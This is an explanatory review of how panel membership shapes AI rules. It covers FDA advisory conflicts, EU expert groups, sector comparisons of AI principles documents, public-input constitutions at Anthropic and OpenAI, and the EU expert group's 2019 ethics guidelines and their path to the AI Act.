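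The effect of exclusion rules also depends on how far back they apply. Several studies in the review by Gentilini and colleagues suggest that members' conflicts became less common after a 2007 law tightened the rules. Yet Hayes, in *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, cites an analysis of 385 meetings after the legal changes, which found that 27% included a voting member with a past financial tie, although current ties were uncommon. The FDA has also paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives whose advocacy groups receive money from drug companies, as Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*.

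The FDA now checks members' interests before each meeting and can exclude a member or grant a waiver. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the agency invited about 29 members to each of the 17 most recent meetings of its committees on opioids. Across those meetings, it excluded members 15 times and granted one waiver for a financial conflict. Outsiders can't easily judge these decisions, because the FDA is more than 13 years late in finalising guidance on how it makes them. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees where the law allowed. Those representatives have no vote on the opioid committees, so removing them can affect a recommendation only by changing what the voting members hear.

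Some medical organisations use a balance rule, under which most of a panel's members must be free of conflicts of interest. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* checked 41 organisations that reported such a rule. Twenty-five of them had issued a guideline in which most of the committee disclosed financial relationships with biomedical companies. Research on guidelines from these organisations would be a poor test of how well a balance rule works, since many of the organisations broke theirs.

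### Seats on the Commission's expert groups

The drug studies link members' ties to their recorded votes. Research on the European Commission's expert groups, which include the 2018 group on AI, has mostly examined only who gets a seat.

*Interest group access to Commission expert groups varies substantially across policy areas* (Vikberg, 2020) summarises a study of the 223 expert groups, out of 731 on the register, that had interest groups among their members in October 2017. Vikberg sorted these organisations into specific interests, which have a direct stake in production, such as business associations and trade unions, and diffuse interests, such as consumer and environmental groups. On most panels, the share of interest groups that represented diffuse interests was close to zero.

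One common explanation is that business has the technical knowledge the Commission needs. If so, business should have a larger share of seats on more technical panels. Vikberg found no such pattern, using the presence of independent experts as a sign that a panel's work was technical. This measure is rough, because independent scientists might supply knowledge that would otherwise come from business.

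The evidence gave more support to a political explanation. The share of diffuse interests was on average 25 percentage points higher on panels dealing with farm subsidies and regional funds than on panels dealing with regulation. Vikberg argues that the public can see who gains from direct spending, so a Commission that wants to avoid opposition has more reason to include groups that speak for the public. Panels run by newer departments also had more diffuse interests, perhaps because older departments kept their old consultation habits. The public importance of a subject had only a small and uncertain effect.

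Across more than 800 expert groups and nearly 3,000 organisations, membership went largely to organisations with greater resources, interests at EU level and established links to officials. Lobbying budgets help organisations get in, though how much depends on the type of organisation. These findings are compatible with Vikberg's account, because a convener can decide roughly how many consumer groups it needs and then choose the ones it already knows.

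The Commission rewrote its rules on expert groups in 2016, after an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It must now generally select members through an open call, except for public authorities. Officials must aim "as far as possible" for a high level of expertise, geographical balance, and a balance of relevant know-how and interests. The rules set no quota, so officials can comply while appointing very few consumer groups if few apply.

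In Vikberg's data, business still had most of the interest-group seats a year after the change. The data come from a single date, so they can't show whether the balance had improved. They also leave out people the Commission appoints in a personal capacity, so an academic with company funding is not counted on either side.

In *Understanding bias better*, Redert and Bursens (2024) make a similar complaint about research on the advisory councils of EU agencies. They say that this research has mainly examined whether business gets more access, and that it remains unknown whether the councils also work in a biased way once members are appointed.

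### How far the findings apply to AI panels

Researchers can check a medical panel's recommendations against trials of whether treatments help patients, as they did with the 192 scenarios in England. Some AI norms can be checked in a similar way, such as a requirement that a safeguard stop a certain share of attacks. But no trial can settle whether governments may score their citizens, or how much risk the public should bear in exchange for useful products, so panel members with no financial ties and all the relevant knowledge could still disagree.

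When GPs and specialists disagree about a therapy, at least one side is probably mistaken about the evidence, and a literature review may help. But a company's engineer and a civil rights lawyer who disagree about a ban may accept the same facts and weigh the harms differently. More evidence would then do less to resolve their disagreement, so the choice of members may matter more than it did on the medical panels.

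The result on exclusive ties probably applies least well to AI panels. An FDA committee usually votes on one company's product, so a vote in favor may hurt that company's rivals. A rule for AI providers binds all of them, so an expert who consults for three providers has three reasons to prefer a mild rule, and those reasons would not cancel out. Providers' interests sometimes conflict, though, since a strict testing requirement might help a large company that can afford it and hurt a smaller competitor.

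Panels also decide in different ways. The English researchers took the median of private ratings and the FDA counts votes, but much AI standards work requires consensus. The small effects in the medical studies may therefore understate how much one objector can influence an AI standards committee.

The shared pool of experts may be a bigger problem in AI than in medicine. Hospitals and universities employ many doctors who can judge a drug trial without working for the drug's maker, but outsiders lack much of what AI developers know about their own models. A convener that excludes everyone with a recent industry tie risks the loss of expertise that Cooper and Golec found at the FDA, with fewer outside specialists available to replace those excluded.

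## Comparing AI principles and model rules by who wrote them

The medical studies could link panel members to their ratings and votes. Most AI principles come with no such record, so researchers have compared the finished texts to see whether companies, governments and non-profit groups write about different things. Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked members of the public to help shape the rules for their models, which comes closer to deliberately changing who writes them.

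### Early collections

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for AI. They searched Google, followed links from pages that list such documents, and checked the documents' references. Private companies issued 19 of the 84 and government agencies issued 18. The 84 also included the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then sorted the tags that concerned ethics into 11 principles.

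No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, privacy in 47, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six.

American organisations issued 20 of the documents and British ones 14. Africa and South America appeared only through international bodies. The search may explain part of that gap, because it covered English, German, French, Italian and Greek and would have missed guidelines available only in Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

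The sectors often agreed on a principle but disagreed about how to put it into practice. To make AI more transparent, data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. An audit can let an outsider find fault with a company, whereas a technical solution usually leaves the company in charge. Companies also wrote much less about discrimination than about fairness and bias.

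In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) used software to compare 27 documents. They chose keywords for ten topics, added words with similar meanings and counted how often each topic came up. Companies mentioned collaboration more often than other publishers did, and mentioned privacy and security less often. Governments mentioned security more and accountability less.

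These differences rest on very few texts. Only four of the 27 documents came from governments, two of them from the same Japanese ministry. Zeng and colleagues also put the principles of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, in the group for academic and non-profit bodies. As with the EU expert group, the industry share depends on whether trade associations are counted as industry.

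Authors in the same group could disagree sharply, and an average for the group would hide this. Among academic and non-profit bodies, for example, the engineering association IEEE wanted AI systems to remain subordinate to human judgement and control. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence wrote that an AI must follow the society's guidelines, as its members do, to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

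### Public, private and non-profit authors

Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, looked for differences more systematically. They scored 112 documents, all available in English and published between January 2016 and July 2019, on 25 topics. A topic got 0 if it was absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for substantive discussion. Two people scored every document separately and then reconciled their scores. The non-profit group included professional associations and universities as well as campaigners.

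| Sector | Documents | Topics covered (of 25) | Average score per topic (0 to 2) | Average length in pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 54 | 16.6 | 1.02 | 39 |
| Non-profit | 32 | 15.5 | 1.02 | 46 |
| Private | 26 | 12 | 0.76 | 14 |

Company documents covered fewer topics, but they covered those topics in about as much depth as documents from the other sectors. The average score per topic counts every absent topic as 0, so covering fewer topics lowers it. When Schiff and colleagues left out the absent topics, all three sectors scored between about 1.5 and 1.63.

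Social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability came up most often overall. Beyond these, the priorities differed:

- Governments and intergovernmental bodies wrote more about unemployment and economic growth, without a matching emphasis on inequality or human rights.
- Non-profits wrote more than companies about accountability, hostile use of AI, misinformation and explainability. They also gave more attention than governments to bias, manipulation and cultural sensitivity.
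- Companies rarely wrote more than the others about anything. Relative to their other topics, they favoured social responsibility, trust, transparency, bias and consent.

Companies favoured some topics, such as bias, that developers can present as having a technical fix. Only about one in five company documents discussed how a specific law applied to AI, compared with a third of non-profit documents and more than half of public-sector ones.

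Artificial general intelligence and threats to human existence were among the least covered topics overall, and the documents that discussed them mostly described the concerns as uncertain or unrealistic. A different balance of companies, governments and non-profits would therefore probably not have brought these risks into a text in 2019. Haas's work on expert networks would suggest that a different mix of disciplines or opinions might have.

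### Participation and breadth

Schiff and colleagues also scored how open the drafting was, from 1 (a single organisation or small committee) to 3 (many organisations or people, for example through workshops or public comments). About three-quarters of public-sector documents scored 2 or 3, and the non-profit results were similar. About three-quarters of company documents scored 1. Documents with less participation tended to cover fewer topics.

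Schiff and colleagues call the correlation between participation and breadth inconclusive, and it may not mean that inviting more people broadens a text. Their regressions looked at one factor at a time. Companies tend to draft without outside participation and to publish narrow documents, so participation and breadth would be correlated across the whole collection even if participation made no difference within any sector. A better test would compare open and closed drafting within one sector, such as government documents.

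The participation scores also relied on what each document disclosed about its own drafting. A 39-page government report has room to list its workshops, while a short company statement may leave out people the company consulted. Causation could also run the other way, since a government that plans a broad strategy has more reason to consult widely.

### Different purposes and readers

Length alone could explain much of the gap in breadth. On the averages in the table, company documents covered almost one topic per page, while government documents covered fewer than one every two pages. Companies chose to write short documents, but a one-page code for engineers will leave topics out whoever drafts it.

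The documents were also written for different readers. In the collection by Jobin and colleagues, 24 of the 84 were addressed to the issuer's own members, employees or similar groups. A national strategy has to deal with unemployment because governments are expected to respond to it, while a software company may see it as someone else's job. Schiff and colleagues call this the perceived scope of responsibility, and they think organisations that draw it narrowly should still be open to criticism.

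The World Economic Forum provides a small example of how a document's purpose affects its content. Jobin and colleagues found that one of the Forum's reports discussed using AI to benefit the environment, while its AI guidelines did not.

In separate work, Schiff, Biddle and colleagues proposed a typology of organisations' motives for publishing such documents. The motives overlap and are hard to assign to a particular organisation, so researchers cannot simply adjust for motive and attribute the remaining differences to who wrote the documents.

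A newer collection leaves out companies, so it does not settle the matter. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 governmental, intergovernmental, civil society and multi-stakeholder organisations. They excluded company guidance because commercial conflicts of interest might have obscured their comparison of non-commercial guidance with what companies do. To study what companies do, they surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten.

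The guidance recommended involving stakeholders to share power with affected communities, understand how a system will be used, anticipate risks, build trust and let the public scrutinise developers. The people surveyed and interviewed did involve stakeholders, but mainly to serve customers or comply with rules. A company and a campaign group could both sign a principle of stakeholder involvement but have different stakeholders in mind.

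### Model rules from the public

Comparing texts with the same purpose gets around some of these problems. Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles, the constitution, guides the model's choice between possible responses. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared the constitution Anthropic was then using for its Claude models with one written by members of the public. Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit.

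The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. On Polis, a website for large-scale discussion, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After voting on 30, they could add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

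The researchers did not simply keep the statements with the most votes. They used voting patterns to divide participants into two opinion groups and, for each statement, multiplied the estimated shares of the groups that agreed:

*group-aware consensus* = *p*₁ × *p*₂

If 90% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.81. If 95% of one group agrees but only half of the other does, it scores 0.475. The cut-off came out at 0.723, so the second statement would fail even if the first group was much larger and most participants agreed with it.

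*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because a majority could not pass a statement that the other opinion group rejected. This protection applied only to the two groups that the analysis found, so a minority too small to form its own group could be outvoted.

The researchers also had a good deal of influence over the text. They supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. In moderation, they cut the 1,127 statements to 275, mostly for reasons such as duplication, nonsense, offensiveness and irrelevance. One statement they removed would have had the AI report illegal activity, which they considered impossible to achieve by changing a constitution. They also merged similar statements and reworded them for training, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose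 the response that is most respectful".

About half the concepts in the public constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what the AI should do, while Anthropic's put more weight on what to avoid. The researchers had selected 95 distinct ideas for the public version, the same number as in Anthropic's, so these differences cannot come from one list being longer.

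Even the overlap is open to interpretation. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which the moderators expanded into a rule about users. Anthropic's constitution included the clause "Choose the response that is least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful." Huang and colleagues counted the two as overlapping on harassment but considered the case borderline. The public rule is about one kind of misconduct, while Anthropic's clause also covers ordinary negativity and could steer a model away from telling a student that an essay is weak.

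### How the two models behaved

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. The models scored almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The publicly guided model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

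The raters also compared how harmful the models were, but it is unclear which model did better because the score is labelled "harmfulness" in the paper's table and "harmlessness" in its text. The difference was barely statistically significant.

On controversial questions with a factual answer, the publicly guided model was more forthcoming. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists believe the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, however, the publicly guided model declined more often, which made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American opinion across the whole political spectrum. A representative sample of Americans had helped to write its rules, but people with strong political opinions may still want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

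The experiment is good evidence that changing a constitution can change a model's behaviour, although each constitution was tested with a single training run. It is weaker evidence that the constitutions differed because different people wrote them, because the methods differed too. Anthropic's list drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public one came from votes on short statements. Anthropic's employees might have produced a more positive text, with less borrowed material, if they too had used Polis. Researchers could separate the effect of the people from that of the procedure by putting employees through the same process. They could also repeat it with a second public sample to see how much the text varies by chance.

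The tests also did not measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained in this way follows a specific principle. A clause that the public voted in might therefore have had little effect on the model.

### OpenAI's public input exercise

OpenAI gave the public a smaller role in shaping its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec or write clauses for it. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

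OpenAI then had an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it looks, because it measures agreement with one model's reading of a document that leaves much open to interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. The model may therefore have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people like.

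Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted, deferred or rejected. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, lists some of the results:

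| Subject | What participants favoured | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Allowing it | Clarified that the existing permission applies whatever the topic, party or politician |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Many wanted more of it | Did not adopt the change, citing the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share supported it | Agreed in principle but deferred it until it had better safeguards |

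In both cases where OpenAI held back, participants wanted fewer restrictions than the company was ready to allow, so giving the public more power would have made these parts of the text more permissive. This contradicts the common assumption that companies always want the milder rule. But participants ranked responses to individual prompts and were not asked to weigh trade-offs between principles, such as erotica against children's safety, or a persuasive message against the effect of millions of them. They might have chosen differently if they had been.

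### What happens when other people judge the rules

In *CoVal*, OpenAI's researchers later released about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated, each for one of 986 prompts (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). They also released a shorter version that keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt. They present the criteria as participants' views, not as OpenAI's policy.

The content of the shorter version depends heavily on who condenses the input. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asked the model to avoid moral or religious commentary, while another asked for relevant Islamic context. The shorter version omitted both but included a criterion on gender equality. Language models and human reviewers chose which criteria to keep, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that the selection often reflects the dominant views among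 participants.

They also tested the criteria in a follow-up, in which 685 of the participants who had helped write them and 297 new ones ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. When the criteria favoured one response over another, people in both groups preferred it a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The similar results suggest that replacing the participants might not have changed the criteria very much on average. But the criteria often failed to predict what an individual wanted, and the follow-up did not ask the newcomers to write their own.

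Exercises of this kind can also miss disagreement when all the responses they offer are similar, because people who want different things may choose the same one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study of 15,000 people in five countries, found that people's preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 language models. OpenAI had tried to avoid offering similar responses by generating three of the four to reflect different opinions about the best answer.

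## The EU expert group that wrote the 2019 ethics guidelines

Outsiders can see what the EU expert group took out of its guidelines by comparing the April 2019 version with the public draft of December 2018. Several members have also described the group's arguments over the text. Members blamed pressure from colleagues for two of the changes, one on uses of AI that should be off limits and the other on the risks of far more advanced AI.

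### Seats and rules

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 of the 52 seats as industry, or 26 with trade associations. In his reply to parliamentary question E-004975/2021, Breton divided the non-industry members of the final group into 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. He did not explain how he had classified the trade associations.

Several members thought other fields and interests had too few seats. Klöver and Fanta found only four experts in ethics. Pachl, of the consumer organisation BEUC, pointed out that no academic specialist in data protection had a seat. Thibault Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation told EUobserver that his organisation got in only after a subsidiary union made room for it. A Commission spokesperson said there were few ethicists because the group's work "didn't only focus on ethics".

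Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator at the Commission, gives the fullest inside account of its procedure in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Members had to seek consensus and could vote only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. Nobody did, although the first page of the guidelines included a note that not every member agreed with every statement.

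Smuha argues that consensus prevented any one set of stakeholders from imposing its views. That holds for additions to the text. When Google's representative proposed copying in part of the company's ethics guidelines, the others refused, according to EUobserver. But consensus also helps members who want something removed, and both of the disputed changes were removals.

Academics had more success getting material added. The group, officially the AI HLEG, took the five ethical principles in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) from AI4People, a project whose authors included two of the group's members, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the AI ethics researcher Virginia Dignum. The final text has only four principles and omits beneficence, or "do good". Smuha lists beneficence among the most controversial points and says that opinions on these points often did not divide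 by stakeholder group.

The members also had little time. They had six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it, while working on a second report about policy and investment. Smuha notes that another Commission group had the same nine months but only nine members. When 52 people disagree about a passage close to a deadline, the quickest solution is often to cut it, no matter which members object to it.

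### How the red lines became concerns

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann of Zalando held several workshops to draw up the red lines. The list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are, according to Klöver and Fanta.

EUobserver reported that after several meetings, the group's chair Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told Metzinger to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger said industry representatives had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving."

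The text was already softer by December 2018, when the public draft listed the four subjects under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". The group said that its members had not agreed on how far these uses raised concerns, and that it might shorten or edit the list. Comparing only the two published versions therefore misses part of the change.

The draft was also inconsistent. In the section on critical concerns, the group wrote that large-scale scoring by public authorities "endangers" people's freedom and autonomy, especially when authorities use it disproportionately or against fundamental rights, and it asked developers to let people opt out. But a few pages earlier, in a section on citizens' rights, the group had in effect set a red line by writing that "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government."

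The April 2019 text lists covert systems, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons among its examples of "critical concerns". The group added guidance on conflicts between principles because people who commented on the draft had asked for it. It accepted that there may be cases "where no ethically acceptable trade-offs can be identified", and wrote that a system should then "not proceed in that form". It described certain fundamental rights as absolute and gave human dignity as an example.

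The group refused to let anyone trade dignity away, so Metzinger overstated the change when he told Klöver and Fanta that no non-negotiable principles remained in the document. But if the document banned citizen scoring, a company planning to sell such a system would know that it must stop. Under the new clause, the company first has to conclude that no acceptable trade-off exists, and it has a strong incentive to find one.

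It is unclear whether a panel with fewer companies would have kept the list. Suppose the chair had called a vote, a simple majority had been enough, and everyone outside industry had supported red lines. The list would have passed by 29 votes to 23 if the three trade association members had also supported it, and the vote would have been tied if they had opposed it. Bergmann, who worked for a company but helped to write the list, could then have broken the tie by supporting it. These assumptions are generous, because nobody has shown that all the academics and public bodies wanted red lines.

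Companies could still have threatened to leave if the group had decided by vote. The guidelines were voluntary, and Smuha explains that industry had seats partly because companies were meant to apply them. In the draft, the group had also promised a way for organisations to endorse the guidelines formally. The guidelines would have been of little use for these purposes if the companies had publicly abandoned them. Ten companies could have made the same threat as 23, so their power came at least partly from the guidelines being voluntary.

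The evidence that industry members pressed for the change is fairly good, but it comes mostly from people who lost the argument. Metzinger is the main witness in both news reports. Pachl supports his account and told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this to them and did not respond to EUobserver. Smuha describes long disputes over other points but does not mention an ultimatum about red lines.

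### Long-term risks and the academics who objected

The December draft had a fifth entry under critical concerns, called "Potential longer-term concerns". The group warned readers that it had been "highly controversial" among the members. It gave three examples:

- **Artificial consciousness:** AI systems with subjective experience, which might suffer and might need rights of their own.
- **Artificial moral agents:** systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them, which could make it harder to hold humans responsible.
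- **Self-improving artificial general intelligence:** AI that is not limited to one field and develops more powerful successors without supervision. Such a system might drift away from human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them".

The group wrote that the probability of such scenarios "may from today's perspective be very low", but that the harm could in some cases be very high. It recommended continuing to consider them and investing in research to reduce the uncertainty.

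In the April text, these scenarios remain only in a footnote. According to the footnote, some members think they could be long-term risks, but "many others consider this unrealistic" (the wording in the English version of Klöver and Fanta's article). Klöver and Fanta reported that Dignum and Floridi in particular had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document. They did not name their source for this or include a reply from either academic.

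Smuha confirms that the dispute was serious, but she does not confirm the threat. She writes that no other point caused as much discussion, and that members were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting. Most agreed that long-term risks should be assessed, but members disagreed about whether those risks included general intelligence and artificial moral agents. Again, the sides often did not match the stakeholder groups.

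In this case, the members' views on AI's future mattered more than who employed them, as one would expect from Haas's account of expert communities, so counting industry seats would not have helped predict the outcome. If Klöver and Fanta are right, two academics with strong opinions used the same tactic as the companies, and it worked because the panel needed agreement. Adding more members who shared Metzinger's view would then have changed little. The outcome might have been quite different if the objectors had been replaced, although others in the group also thought the scenarios unrealistic.

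The public consultation gives a rough idea of what other people would have written. It drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Smuha reports that the commenters were as divided as the members. The commenters chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample either. But few of the AI documents that Schiff and colleagues studied contained serious discussion of these risks, which suggests that many other panels would have published something close to the footnote.

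The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who had no seat on the group, also tried to influence the passage. He had commented on the draft, and towards the end of the process he worked with Metzinger on some text, none of which reached the final version. He agreed with Metzinger that the legal foundation of the guidelines was excellent but that the substance on long-term risks had suffered.

### Company money and the academic members

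Floridi's funding makes the long-term risk episode harder to interpret. EUobserver reported that he had declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles published while he was on the expert group. In 2019 he also joined Google's short-lived ethics council. Andrea Renda, who held a Google-funded chair, was also a senior research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Google, Facebook and Microsoft each paid €15,000 a year for membership there and took part in the think tank's task force on AI, which he chaired.

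Both academics denied any influence, and Facebook told EUobserver that it did not tie contributions to positions or results. It is also unclear what a technology company would have gained from deleting the long-term risks. The passage imposed no duty on anyone and mainly asked for research. A company might have disliked the publicity, but it might equally have preferred a debate about machines in the distant future to one about face recognition. Floridi may have thought the scenarios implausible, as many academics without such funding did.

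Companies had a clearer interest in the red lines, since a ban could have closed off a market. But on that issue the witnesses blamed industry representatives, not academics with industry funding.

EUobserver's list of institutions with ties to Big Tech includes several large technical universities and research centres, among them the Technical University of Vienna. Sabine Köszegi, a professor there, was one of the members who described the anger at Google's attempt to insert its own guidelines. She did not object to the wording but said what Google did in practice was "not okay". Her university's funding evidently did not stop her from criticising the company.

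Mohamed Abdalla, who has compared Big Tech's lobbying with the tobacco industry's, thinks funding works through self-selection, so he would not expect it to silence everyone. He worries that views sympathetic to the companies become too prominent in universities and policymaking. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who turned down Google's money, considers it nearly impossible for AI researchers to avoid industry funding altogether. If Stark is right, even a determined convener would have found it difficult to replace nine academics who had industry ties with nine who did not.

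Researchers studying FDA committees could compare members' ties with their votes. The EU group adopted the guidelines without a vote and nobody wrote a dissenting opinion, so there is no similar record of who opposed what. EUobserver's findings show that the ties existed, but not whether the funded members behaved differently from their colleagues.

### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger accused industry of "ethics washing", by which he meant holding ethical debates to delay or prevent laws. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also thought them the best in the world on the subject. These judgements are compatible, because guidelines can be better than any others and still serve mainly to delay legislation.

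There is some evidence of delay. The group began discussing laws in 2018, but according to Klöver and Fanta it stopped in November because it feared that the guidelines would be late. The delay benefited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the members stopped because the Commission had asked 52 people for two reports on a tight schedule. That would have happened with any membership, and it does not show that companies planned the delay.

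Smuha rejects the charge. She argues that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, so critics who objected to that should have complained to the Commission. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and no one had declared a pause on new ones. As the group's coordinator, she had a stake in its reputation, but she is right about the mandate. The Commission had decided before the first meeting that the guidelines would not be binding, and even a panel of consumer advocates could not have changed that.

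Criticism from outside the panel improved how the guidelines dealt with the law, although they remained voluntary. Many commenters on the draft thought the group had confused ethics with law, and some suspected ethics washing. The group set up a small legal task force to review the document. In the December version, trustworthy AI had two components, an ethical purpose and technical robustness, and compliance with the law was part of the first. The April version made "lawful" a separate component. The group also repeated that its guidelines were not meant to replace or discourage regulation.

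Other members judged the guidelines by what they had wanted from them. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl called them a breakthrough by a "very diverse" group and praised the plan to test the assessment list, a set of practical questions for developers, in companies and public bodies. She had helped lead the work on the list. Access Now, a digital rights group that also had a seat, supported the expert group's aims in *Laying down the law on AI* but insisted that voluntary guidelines could only be a first step. Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that the guidelines were "far too little" and that the debate should be about legislation on product safety, data protection and liability.

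### The recommendations of June 2019

The group's second report came out on 26 June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who disagreed about the need for stricter laws, were jointly responsible for drafting the proposals on regulation.

The expert group raised red lines again in this report. ALLAI, an organisation that Dignum co-founded, lists a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals among the most striking recommendations in its summary, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The group also asked policymakers to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance, and to define red lines in dialogue with stakeholders. According to Smuha, the group asked lawmakers to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns" from the guidelines. For systems that could significantly affect people's lives, it wanted them to consider mandatory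 traceability, auditability and checks before use.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry controlled the group. The membership was largely the same in June as in April, and companies had more reason to keep prohibitions out of the June report, because it was addressed to the EU institutions and member states, which could turn it into law.

A weaker version of the capture argument is still plausible. Industry members may have accepted a ban that barely affected their business and resisted bans that would have affected it more. The group's clearest ban was on mass scoring, a practice its members associated with China and one that probably mattered little to the European companies on the panel. Face recognition was a bigger business, and the group asked only for stronger limits on it. The group also left the remaining red lines for others to define. IIEA's *An EU Approach to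 AI* notes that the group also cautioned against excessive regulation and wanted rules in proportion to risk.

Pachl was not satisfied with the section she had helped to draft, and told EUobserver that the recommendations on regulation had become "a rather watered-down part of the overall report". In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Access Now welcomed the proposed ban on scoring but objected that the report's main aim was to spread AI as quickly as possible. Veale (2020) argued in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* that the recommendations had significant shortcomings.

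Criticism also came from the opposite direction. Chivot (2019), in *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, approved of the proposals on research and talent but thought that the group had put too much weight on ethics and missed a chance to reform the EU's data protection law. Criticism from both sides suggests that the group could have written a report friendlier to companies, though it does not prove that the report was balanced.

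### From recommendations to the AI Act

Several of the subjects on Metzinger and Bergmann's list eventually reached the AI Act, though not all of them as bans.

| Use of AI | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | Recommendations, June 2019 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | A danger to freedom and autonomy; people should have an opt-out | Ban on mass-scale scoring | Bans scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
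| Identifying people without consent | "Strong concerns" unless law or core values clearly justify it | Stronger limits on biometrics; no disproportionate surveillance | Bans live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI that people may mistake for a human | People must always know, or be able to check | Proposals for AI systems to identify themselves | No general ban, but a duty to inform people |
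| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's resolution on them | Listed among uses with harmful effects | Systems used only for military purposes are outside its scope |

The Act therefore contains prohibitions that the group left out of its guidelines. Any influence industry had over the April text did not keep these prohibitions out of the law. Companies may still have gained several years without a specific EU ban, and nobody knows whether an earlier list of red lines would have made lawmakers act sooner.

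It is also uncertain how much the group contributed to the bans. The European Commission describes the group's work as central to the EU's approach to AI. But in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission had written its February 2020 White Paper on AI without direct input from the group. They said the members had to read about it in the press, and concluded that the group's few ethicists had served as "a fig leaf".

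The White Paper also dropped a proposed restriction, a five-year moratorium on face recognition in public spaces. The moratorium appeared in a version leaked in January 2020, but the published version called only for a "broad European debate", MIT Technology Review reported. Veale told the magazine that the Commission often takes more extreme positions in early drafts as a tactic. If the Commission never expected the moratorium to survive, its deletion is weaker evidence of outside pressure. Metzinger's red lines seem different, because he protested publicly when they were removed.

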